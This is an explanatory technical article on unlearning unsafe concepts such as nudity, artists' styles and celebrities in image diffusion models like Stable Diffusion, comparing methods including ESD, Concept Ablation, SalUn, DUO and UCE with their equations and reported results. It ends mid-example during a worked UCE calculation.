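# Unlearning unsafe concepts in image generators, and how it relates to unlearning in language models

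## What it means to unlearn a concept in an image generator

Concept unlearning means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, a living painter's style or a particular person's face. Many papers call it concept erasure. The chosen concept is called the target concept, and everything the model should still be able to draw is called the retained concepts.

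Unlearning is needed because developers train image generators on enormous collections of captioned pictures from the web, much of which is unsuitable for a general audience. CompVis, the German university group behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, warned in its *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* that the training data contained adult material and that the model was not fit for use in products without additional safety mechanisms. Most research on concept unlearning uses version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, run and modify its weights, the numerical values that training adjusts.

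### How Stable Diffusion makes an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image by removing predicted noise step by step. Training starts from the other end, with real images that the developers deliberately spoil. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, added a little Gaussian noise to each training image at each of 1,000 steps. There is no need to go through the steps one at a time, because a single formula gives the noisy image at any step $t$:

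$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. With Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, less than one per cent of the original image's amplitude is left at the last step.

A neural network called the denoiser then receives the noisy image and the step number, and has to predict the noise. Its training loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, steps and noise samples:

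$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the denoiser's weights. Ho and colleagues derived this loss from a bound on the likelihood of the data and then dropped the weighting that the derivation calls for, because the pictures came out better without it. To generate an image, the system begins with pure noise, subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise, adds some fresh noise, and repeats until it reaches the first step.

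A concept exists in the model as a tendency to predict noise in a particular way, so the weights contain no separate entry for it that a developer could delete. Unlearning the concept means changing those predictions.

Because working on full-size images is slow, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues moved the whole process into a compressed space in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). They trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that shrinks an image to a small array (the latent, $z$) and restores it. The denoiser then works only on latents. Stable Diffusion 1.4 compresses a 512 by 512 pixel image into a latent of 64 by 64 positions with four values each, which is 48 times fewer numbers.

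The prompt enters through a text encoder, the network that turns it into the vectors that steer the denoiser. Stable Diffusion uses a ready-made one from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and its developers kept it fixed while they trained the denoiser. The vectors reach the denoiser through cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

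The queries $Q$ come from the denoiser's current representation of the image. The keys $K$ and values $V$ are the prompt's vectors multiplied by learned matrices, and $d$ is a scaling constant. Each position in the image compares its query with every word's key and receives a mixture of the words' values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the output as linear combinations of text embeddings, weighted by their correlation with image features.

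Cross-attention is an obvious place to intervene, but other parts of the denoiser can also contribute to a concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compares two similar car images made from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention, which relates parts of the image to one another, contributed either way. The comparison illustrates this for only one concept, but it gives a reason to doubt that cutting the link between a word and a picture is enough.

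Image generators usually strengthen the effect of the prompt with a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blanked out the conditioning information at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. For a text-to-image model the blank can simply be an empty caption, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains, and CompVis dropped the text 10 per cent of the time in the last stage of training version 1.4. When the model generates an image, the denoiser makes both predictions at every step and the system combines them:

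$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t,c,t) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

The first term is the prediction without a prompt, $c$ is the encoded prompt, and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the difference that the prompt makes, at some cost in the variety of the images. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with $w = \alpha - 1$.)

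The difference in square brackets points roughly towards images that fit the prompt. Ho and Salimans motivate it with Bayes' rule, by which a model of how likely an image is with and without a caption implicitly contains a classifier that can estimate how well the caption fits the image. They caution that the difference between two outputs of a real network is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier. With a negative coefficient, the same difference steers the image away from $c$, and several unlearning methods build on this.

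### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset. Users do it to teach an image generator a new subject or style, and many unlearning methods are also fine-tuning, but with an unusual objective.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so practitioners often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small add-on beside it:

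$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one, so their product has the same shape as $W_0$ but far fewer adjustable numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count as $n_{\text{lr}}(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$, against $n_{\text{in}}n_{\text{out}}$ for the full matrix. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and an inner dimension of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The technique also works on image models, where it reduces the compute needed to unlearn a concept and the compute anyone else needs to change the unlearned model again.

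### Machine unlearning in its original sense

The word "unlearning" comes from the older problem of removing one person's data from a trained model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS position paper by machine-learning and legal scholars, links much of the early interest to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Article 17 of that law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Many researchers took this to cover models trained on the data as well, although the legal question is still open. Deleting an entire model at one person's request would be extreme, so they looked for ways to remove only that person's contribution.

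Suppose a developer trained a model on a dataset $D$ and now has to make it forget a subset $S$. The unlearned model should behave as if the developer had trained it on $D$ without $S$ from the start. The surest way to get such a model is to delete $S$ and retrain from scratch, which the literature often calls the "gold standard". Because retraining takes so much computation, researchers have developed substitutes that need less. Some arrange the original training so that only part of it needs repeating. Others adjust the trained weights, with a proof that, under stated assumptions, the result is close to a retrained model. Cooper and colleagues point out that researchers designed most of these methods for classifiers, and that the first kind works only if developers planned for it before training.

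This definition requires a list of examples to forget, but a concept such as nudity has no ready-made list. Gandikota and colleagues made this point in distinguishing their task from machine unlearning, noting that a model may have learned a visual concept from a large and unknown part of its training data. Explicit photographs are the obvious candidates for deletion, but nude figures also appear in paintings, sculpture and medical illustration, and swimwear photographs show most of the body. Deleting only pornography may leave the model with enough examples to generate nudity, but deleting every picture of bare skin will damage its ability to draw people at all.

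Cooper and colleagues describe the difficulty more generally by distinguishing observed information, which is literally present in the training data, from latent information, which a model can derive from patterns across many examples. They treat "Spiderman" as a higher-order concept that combines both. Deleting all copyrighted pictures of Spiderman would still leave photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes, and deleting everything related to spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would remove far more than intended. They give a parallel example from safety, where the contents of a school chemistry curriculum are enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, even though each item is harmless on its own.

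They also give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set had no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the set included personal photographs of the character, for instance from Disney World. This is good evidence that lists of what to delete are easily incomplete, but weaker evidence that a model can assemble a concept from its parts, since the photographs did show Mickey Mouse.

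### Removal and suppression

Cooper and colleagues mainly argue that people now use "unlearning" for two different goals: removal, which takes the effect of particular training data out of a model, and suppression, which makes particular content less likely to appear in the model's outputs. They also argue that neither guarantees the other, though researchers and policymakers often treat success at one as success at the other.

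Suppressing a concept does not guarantee its removal, because a model can stop displaying something that its weights still represent. The information may then resurface under unusual or adversarial use. Even if a developer deletes examples and retrains from scratch, the new model can still produce similar content by generalising from the remaining data, or a user can supply the missing information in the prompt. Developers usually test unlearning by prompting the model and inspecting its outputs, so a good result is mainly evidence about those outputs.

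Removal and suppression need slightly different definitions for concepts, because no agreed set of examples defines a concept. A concept is removed when the model no longer has what it needs to produce it. A concept is suppressed when the model does not show it under the tested conditions, whether or not the model still has what it needs to produce it. Every removal would look like suppression in a test with ordinary prompts, and telling them apart is most of the difficulty in judging this research.

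Researchers disagree about whether concept unlearning removes a concept or suppresses it. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method removes the concept from the model's parameters. Cooper and colleagues classify methods that modify a trained model through further training or editing as suppression, and add that these resemble alignment techniques more than unlearning. David Bau is an author of both papers. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, likewise define the formal goal as a condition on outputs. Given a prompt that includes the target concept, the model should not return an image typical of it. A model could meet that condition and still hold everything it needs to draw the concept.

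Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, observe that unlearning methods typically assume a model represents different concepts at least partly separately, so that a developer can alter one and leave the rest alone. When concepts share parts, as nudity and ordinary human anatomy do, thoroughly unlearning one tends to damage the other.

Suppression may be enough for many purposes. Cooper and colleagues think it is often what interested parties really care about, and a company that runs its own image service can combine a modified model with filters on prompts and pictures. The difference between suppression and removal matters most when the developer no longer controls the model.

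### Why researchers turned to the weights

Stable Diffusion's first release came with a filter that checked finished images for explicit content. The filter was a separate component, with its own folder in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* repository next to those for the text encoder and the denoiser. An operator who runs the model on a private server can keep the filter in place, but Gandikota and colleagues stressed that users can easily switch it off once the code and weights are public. They raised the same objection to methods that steer the image away from unwanted content during generation, which also work only if the user runs the software as supplied. Cooper and colleagues argue more generally that open-weight models cannot enforce system-level guardrails by themselves, so whoever builds a product on one has to add them.

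The other established option was to clean the training data and retrain from scratch. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this, but their model still produced some explicit images. Gandikota and colleagues say the retraining took 150,000 GPU-hours, though CompVis reports the same figure for version 1, so it is best treated as a rough indication of scale. A developer who discovers a new problem after release would need a similar amount of computing time to retrain again.

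Changing the finished weights was meant to avoid both problems. The last stage of training for version 1.4 alone took 225,000 steps with 2,048 images in each, or about 460 million image presentations. Gandikota and colleagues unlearned a concept in 1,000 steps with a batch size of one, using a short description of the concept and no new images. Each of their steps takes extra computation because the model has to generate its own partly denoised images, but the whole process still takes far less computation than that last stage of training.

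Their paper appeared in 2023, when, according to Xie and colleagues, attention to the field began to grow. Most of the work since then has been on diffusion models, but *Obliviate* (2026) extends unlearning to autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues also made the much stronger claim that nobody could circumvent the erasure, even with access to the weights, and that an unlearned model was therefore safe to distribute. This claim does not follow from the weakness of filters. Someone who can download a model can also search for inputs its developers never tried, or train it further, and LoRA had already reduced the computing resources needed for further training.

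## Unlearning by retraining the generator

In the survey by Kim and Qi, methods that continue to train a finished generator outnumber each of the alternatives. Most of them train the denoiser to make a different prediction when the prompt asks for the target concept. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe a shared objective with two parts, which in slightly more general notation is

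$$\min_\theta\;\underbrace{\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-y\rVert^2}_{\text{unlearning}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,r,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,r,t)\rVert^2}_{\text{retention}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the original weights, which stay frozen, and $\theta$ are the weights being trained, which start as a copy of $\theta^*$. The prompt $c$ describes the target concept, $r$ describes a retained concept, and $y$ is the noise prediction the developer wants for $c$ after retraining. $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss protects retained concepts.

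A low unlearning loss means that the model predicts $y$ for the prompts and noisy images it met in training. It does not follow that the model does so for other descriptions of the same concept, or that the concept is gone from its weights. The retention term has a similar gap, because training can cover only a small sample of everything the model should still draw. The methods below differ mainly in their choice of $y$, in the examples they need and in the weights they change. (Closed-form edits pursue a similar objective but solve for the new weights directly.)

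### ESD

Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023. It needs only a short description of the target concept, because the original model supplies everything else. ESD is still a common baseline. For example, it is used in *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which deals with flow-matching models, a newer relative of diffusion models.

Gandikota and colleagues started from the images that the new model should produce. An image should become less likely the better it fits the target concept $c$:

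$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Bayes' rule gives $P(c\mid x)=P(x\mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to the image gets rid of $P(c)$, which does not depend on the image, and leaves

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\left[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right]$$

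For a noisy image, a diffusion model's noise prediction is an estimate of this kind of gradient, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the step. The factor is the same in every term, so noise predictions can take the place of the gradients. Let $u$ be the original model's noise prediction without a prompt and $v$ its prediction with the prompt $c$. The training target for the new model's prediction with $c$ is then

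$$y=u-\eta\,(v-u)$$

This is classifier-free guidance with a negative coefficient. As with ordinary guidance, the derivation motivates the formula but does not guarantee that the model will produce exactly the distribution the derivation started from.

At each training step, the model being trained produces a partly denoised image from the concept's description. The frozen original model predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the description and once without it. The formula combines the two predictions into $y$, and the optimiser moves the prediction of the model being trained towards $y$.

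Each prediction by Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an array of 16,384 numbers. Suppose that, for one of these numbers, the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.8 with the concept's name. The name raises the prediction by 0.6, so with $\eta=1$ the new target is $0.2-0.6=-0.4$.

Guidance magnifies the change when the model generates an image. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's combined prediction was $0.2+7.5\times0.6=4.7$. If training succeeds and the prediction without a prompt is still 0.2, the new combined prediction is $0.2+7.5\times(-0.4-0.2)=-4.3$. The concept's name now steers the image away from the concept as strongly as it used to steer towards it. With $\eta=0$, the name would have no effect, and the combined prediction would be 0.2. With $\eta=3$, the combined prediction would be $-13.3$.

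A larger $\eta$ unlearns more and damages more. Gandikota and colleagues unlearned nudity at three strengths and tested the models on I2P, a public set of prompts for measuring how often an image generator produces inappropriate content. They also had a classifier identify ordinary objects in the models' pictures:

| $\eta$ | Nudity detections removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
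| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from 1 to 10 raised unlearning by nine percentage points but caused almost five times as much damage. *Obliviate* reports a similar trade-off in autoregressive generators, where image quality dropped at a higher $\eta$ in some models than in others.

The side effects also depend on which layers the developer trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so the change depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. ESD-u trains only the rest of the denoiser. When Gandikota and colleagues unlearned Van Gogh's style, ESD-x left other painters' styles nearly untouched, while ESD-u also removed some of Van Gogh's features from them. They therefore recommend ESD-x for named artists, and ESD-u for nudity because a model can produce nudity from prompts that never mention it.

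*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) likewise reports that ESD-x preserves retained concepts and that ESD-u can significantly damage them. However, it describes ESD-u as training all parameters, which is not how Gandikota and colleagues defined it.

ESD has particular trouble with whole classes of objects. Gandikota and colleagues made ten ESD-u models, each with one class unlearned, and ran a classifier on 500 pictures per class. On average, the classifier recognised the unlearned object in 12.6 per cent of pictures, down from 78.2 per cent. Recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent. Unlearning French horns almost eliminated them from the pictures but did the most damage to the other classes. Recognition of churches fell only from 73.8 to 54.2 per cent, because the model sometimes removed the crosses but kept the buildings.

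These failures are consistent with ESD's design. ESD pushes the model away from whatever the concept's name adds to a prediction, and for some concepts that may be little more than a distinctive detail. As *CRCE* (2025) points out, ESD also takes no account of related or unrelated concepts, so nothing in its loss keeps them unchanged. The replacement can be arbitrary because $y$ points away from the concept but not towards any particular alternative. According to *All but One* (2023), ESD tends to turn the target concept into completely unrelated content.

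### Concept Ablation

In Concept Ablation, which appeared at about the same time as ESD, the developer chooses what replaces the target concept. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion to treat a request for the target concept as a request for a broader one, which they call the anchor concept. A prompt for Grumpy Cat, a famous internet cat, then produces an ordinary cat, and a prompt for a Van Gogh produces a generic painting.

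To prepare the training data for an object or character, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about the substitute, such as "photo of a cat", and generated 1,000 pictures from them with the original model. They then made a second version of each prompt with the target's name in it. The main version of the method uses the loss

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,a,t)\right)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert\right]$$

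where $x_t$ is a noisy picture of the substitute, $a$ is the substitute's prompt, $c$ is the matching prompt for the target, and $w_t$ is a weight for each step. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", means that the optimiser treats the prediction for the ordinary cat as a fixed goal and changes only the prediction for Grumpy Cat. The model in training supplies both predictions, which saves the memory for a second network but assumes that its idea of an ordinary cat hardly changes. A simpler version pairs the target's prompts with pictures of the substitute and applies the normal training loss. It learned more slowly, with results that were equal or worse.

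Concept Ablation includes a retention term, which is the normal training loss on pictures of the substitute with their own prompts. This term is necessary because the substitute's name can be part of the target's name. Without it, unlearning "Grumpy Cat" could also change what the model generates for "cat".

Kumari and colleagues compared training the cross-attention layers, the text embeddings and the whole denoiser. Training only the embeddings worked well on correctly spelled prompts but poorly on prompts with small misspellings, and training cross-attention was more robust. Training the whole denoiser worked best for stopping the model from reproducing particular training images. For eight such images, the share of near-copies fell from 60.1 to 0.3 per cent.

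The method's weakness is that it redirects particular prompts. After Kumari and colleagues unlearned Van Gogh's style, the model could still generate one of his famous paintings when prompted with its title, so they had to unlearn the title separately. Related styles such as Monet's sometimes got slightly worse. They also wrote that a user with the weights could reintroduce the concept, a much more cautious position than Gandikota and colleagues' claim that nobody could circumvent ESD.

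### How the substitute affects other concepts

Kumari and colleagues concluded that the method was robust to the choice of substitute, because "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae" both worked for Grumpy Cat. But both substitutes are close to the target, and Bui and colleagues found large differences when they compared a wider range.

The researchers chose 25 object classes in five groups (dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings, and equipment) and generated 500 pictures of each before and after unlearning. A classifier counted a picture as correct if the right class was among its top five predictions. When they unlearned the English springer spaniel by mapping it to an empty prompt, the springer disappeared and the other dogs became much harder to generate. Most vehicles, instruments and buildings hardly changed. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church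 bells). The original model already generated these poorly, and they got worse whatever the researchers unlearned.

Bui and colleagues then unlearned the same concepts with seven kinds of substitute. Synonyms caused the least damage but were the least effective, since a synonym looks the same as the target. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Among the substitutes that still unlearned the target, close relatives, such as a Clumber spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck, preserved the other concepts best. In every case the damage stayed mostly within the target's group, so the choice of substitute affected the amount of damage more than which concepts were damaged.

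Their own method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches for a suitable substitute $s$ during training:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{s}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(s)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\epsilon_\theta(s)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(s)\rVert^2\right]$$

The search looks for an $s$ that makes the loss large, and the training step then changes the weights to reduce it. The unlearning term rules out synonyms of the target, because the model's predictions for them are already close to its prediction for the target. The retention term is largest for the concepts that the weight change disturbs most, which are usually the target's close relatives. In practice, $s$ is a weighted mixture of a few words from a fixed vocabulary.

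When Bui and colleagues unlearned five of ten object classes at once, a classifier still recognised 73.6 per cent of pictures of the other five, against 78.0 per cent for the original model. The figure was 44.2 per cent for Concept Ablation and 41.2 per cent for ESD, although all three methods removed the unwanted classes from at least 95 per cent of pictures. This is strong evidence that a careful choice of substitute protects related objects. For sensitive content, a developer would also have to check that the substitute, a close relative of the unwanted concept, is itself acceptable. In the nudity test the search found harmless substitutes such as "Model", "Drawing" and "Toy", but the objective does not require substitutes to be harmless.

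### Gradient ascent and task vectors

ESD and Concept Ablation work through prompts. Another approach starts from pictures of the target concept and trains the model to be worse at producing them. Its simplest form is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the normal denoising loss on those pictures instead of reducing it.

Almost any bad prediction increases the loss, so a model that produces only noise scores as well as one that draws something harmless. Kumari and colleagues tried a version that stopped rewarding the model for increasing the loss beyond a certain point and penalised it for moving far from its original weights. With longer training, the model still drifted towards noisy images, and related concepts were damaged. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports similar damage in a small generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled pictures.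 Gradient ascent on aeroplanes also spoiled the pictures of other classes, and the model could still draw aeroplanes when it was instead trained further on only the other classes.

Task vectors also start from pictures, but they avoid training against the concept. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's denoiser to become better at the target concept, using real and generated pictures of it. They then calculated how the weights had changed and moved the original weights in the opposite direction:

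$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta^*-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta^*)$$

where $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the fine-tuned weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Every picture had an empty caption during fine-tuning, so the change in weights is not tied to any word. This addresses the main weakness that Pham, Marshall and colleagues see in ESD, which is that its loss depends on the concept's name and may affect only inputs close to that name.

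An edit with a small $\alpha$ could stop the model from responding to the concept's name while other inputs still produced the concept. A larger $\alpha$ blocked more of those inputs but made the model worse at unrelated subjects. Leaving some layers out of the edit improved this tradeoff, though the best layers to leave out differed between concepts. Pham, Marshall and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by testing the edited model on a varied set of inputs, all of which made the original model produce the concept.

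Subtraction also assumes that reversing the change that strengthened a concept will weaken that concept and little else. Nobody has fully explained this assumption. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear exactly when subtraction works, and that they do not know how to unlearn many concepts without seriously degrading the model.

### SalUn

Fan and colleagues tried to limit the damage by choosing which weights to change. Their method, saliency unlearning or SalUn, first measures how sensitive the denoising loss on pictures of the target concept is to each weight. It then builds a mask from the sensitive ones:

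$$m=\mathbb{1}\!\left(\left|\nabla_\theta\,\ell_f(\theta^*)\right|\geq\gamma\right)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the denoising loss on the pictures to forget and $\gamma$ is a threshold. A weight gets a 1 if the size of its gradient reaches the threshold and a 0 otherwise, and training changes only the weights with a 1. Fan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the median gradient size, so half of the weights can change.

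SalUn's mask can be combined with several unlearning losses. For image generators, SalUn trains the model's prediction for the target concept to match its prediction for a different concept on the same noisy picture. To retain other concepts, it also applies the normal training loss to pictures of them. SalUn therefore needs pictures of both the target and the retained concepts, while ESD needs only the target's name.

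In the CIFAR-10 generator, a random mask of the same kind gave noisy images and damaged other classes, which suggests that the choice of weights matters as well as their number. On ten object classes in Stable Diffusion, SalUn kept the unlearned class out of 99.82 per cent of pictures on average and ESD out of 99.40 per cent. For pictures of other classes, the average FID (a measure of the statistical distance between two sets of images, where lower is better) was 1.22 with SalUn and 1.49 with ESD, though ESD had the better FID for four of the ten classes. ESD's unlearning score here is much better than in the tests by Gandikota and colleagues, where the unlearned object was still recognisable in 12.6 per cent of pictures, so small differences between methods may come from the set-up.

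SalUn selects weights that matter for the target concept, but those weights may matter for other concepts too. Nudity and clothed human figures, for example, probably depend on many of the same weights. When concepts overlap this much, the mask gives the related concept limited protection, and the model's ability to draw it depends mostly on the retention term.

### DUO

A picture of a naked woman in a forest shows nudity, but also a woman, a forest and a style of photography. If a developer trains the model against the whole picture, the loss does not distinguish the nudity from the rest. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called DUO, which trains the model on pairs of pictures that differ as little as possible except in the unsafe content.

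They made the pairs with SDEdit, an image-editing technique. It adds noise to an unsafe picture, enough to blur the details but not the overall composition, and then removes the noise while steering away from the unsafe concept. The result has much the same layout and setting. Generating a new picture from a reworded prompt was less useful, because the person and the background often changed as well.

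DUO then treats unlearning as a matter of preference, with the safe picture as the better answer in each pair. It adapts Direct Preference Optimization, a way of training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Let $d^+$ be the new model's squared error on the noisy safe picture minus the original model's error on it, and let $d^-$ be the same difference for the unsafe picture. The loss is

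$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\,(d^+-d^-)\right)+\lambda\,\lVert\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_T)-\epsilon_\theta(x_T)\rVert^2$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the model gets better at denoising the safe picture or worse at denoising the unsafe one. If the error falls by 0.1 on the safe picture and rises by 0.3 on the unsafe one, then $d^+-d^-=-0.4$, and the preference part of the loss is lower than at the start of training, when both differences are zero. Features that the two pictures share largely cancel out.

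Unlike gradient ascent, this loss pushes the model less as the gap between the pictures grows. The parameter $\beta$ controls how soon that happens, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original. When Park and colleagues made $\beta$ very small, the method behaved almost like plain gradient ascent on the unsafe pictures and descent on the safe ones, and the images deteriorated. They applied the retention term only to pure noise, $x_T$, where generation starts, so that it would not protect unsafe features visible at later steps.

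DUO trains a LoRA add-on and leaves out the cross-attention layers to make the change depend less on the text. In a test on nudity, 64 pairs were enough, and more brought no clear benefit. After unlearning nudity, the model had an FID of 13.59 on ordinary captions, close to the original model's 13.52.

Violence was harder to unlearn than nudity. Park and colleagues had to divide it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, train an add-on for each and merge the four. Training was less stable, the merged model blocked violence less completely than the nudity model blocked nudity, and in one configuration the FID rose to 18.28. A method based on pairs works best when the developer can identify the unwanted feature and edit it out, which is difficult when a scene is violent because of the relation between the people in it. Park and colleagues also warn that DUO may affect harmless concepts that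 look very similar to the unsafe one.

### Diversified Unlearning

Collecting unsafe pictures is unpleasant and sometimes legally difficult, so methods that need only text are still worth improving. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these methods are flawed because they represent a concept by a single keyword. People can describe the same concept in many ways, and a keyword also overlaps with related concepts. "Man" and "woman", for example, both involve faces and bodies, so unlearning one tends to damage the other.

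Their add-on, Diversified Unlearning, puts the target concept into many contexts and adds the same context to the substitute. Where the earlier approach maps "Henry Cavill" to "a man", theirs also maps "Henry Cavill waving" to "a man waving". The unlearning term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(k+c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(k+a)\rVert^2$$

where $k$ is a context, $c$ the target and $a$ the substitute. Because the waving is on both sides, the model has no reason to unlearn it. A language model writes the contexts, and a recognition model checks that each prompt reliably produces the concept before training begins. Most tests used 20 prompt sets per concept. The add-on needs no collected pictures and changes the same weights as the method it extends. (For methods that edit cross-attention directly, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues mix the contexts into the prompt's vectors instead.)

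Pham, Nguyen and colleagues unlearned ten celebrities at once and had a vision-language model score how closely the pictures resembled the celebrities. The add-on lowered ESD's score for the unlearned celebrities from 11.78 to 5.50 per cent and raised its score for other celebrities, which should stay high, from 31.68 to 46.15 per cent. On the I2P prompts, it reduced nudity detections with ESD from 377 to 212. For the nudity test, they trained the cross-attention layers, although Gandikota and colleagues had recommended the other layers. That may be why plain ESD left 377 of the original model's 743 detections in this test but only 134 of 796 in its first test. Some of the add-on's benefit may therefore come from compensating for a weak choice of layers.

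Some results got worse. With ACE, which was already very effective, nudity detections rose slightly, from 39 to 49. With UCE, a closed-form edit, the video-game character Mario became more recognisable after unlearning. More elaborate contexts helped up to a point, but when a prompt described a whole scene with other people in it, the celebrity contributed less to the prediction and unlearning became less effective.

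Training on a longer list of prompts covers more of a concept, but it still affects only the descriptions on the list and whatever the model generalises from them. Adversarial training also searches for inputs that still produce the concept and trains on those.

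## Unlearning by direct weight edits and by steering generation

Retraining changes a model's weights in many small steps. Developers can skip these steps for cross-attention because it uses plain matrices to turn the prompt's vectors into keys and values. Once they decide what those matrices should output for a list of concepts, they can calculate the new weights with ordinary algebra. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and correct the image while the model is generating it.

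### UCE

The best-known direct edit is Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, adapted partly from methods for editing facts in language models. (Gandikota was also the first author of the ESD paper.) The developer lists a set $E$ of concepts to change, with a replacement for each, and a set $P$ of concepts to hold fixed. UCE then looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

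$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

Here $c_i$ and $c_j$ are text vectors, $W^{\text{old}}$ is the original matrix, and $v_i^*$ is the original matrix's output for the replacement. For a painter's style the replacement can be "art". For nudity it is an empty prompt. This is a least-squares problem, so setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

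$$W=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

UCE applies the formula to the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which takes less than a minute. The inverse in the formula exists only if the listed vectors span the space of text vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 that space has 768 dimensions, so a short list cannot span it. The supplement to *Unified Concept Editing* (2024) therefore adds one preservation term for each axis of the space, which also discourages large changes to the matrix.

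A two-dimensional example shows what the edit does to concepts that nobody listed. Suppose the original matrix is the identity, so that every vector comes out unchanged. The developer wants to send the target $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and hold $(0.6,0.8)$ fixed. These two vectors already span the plane, so no extra terms are needed, and the formula gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\1.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

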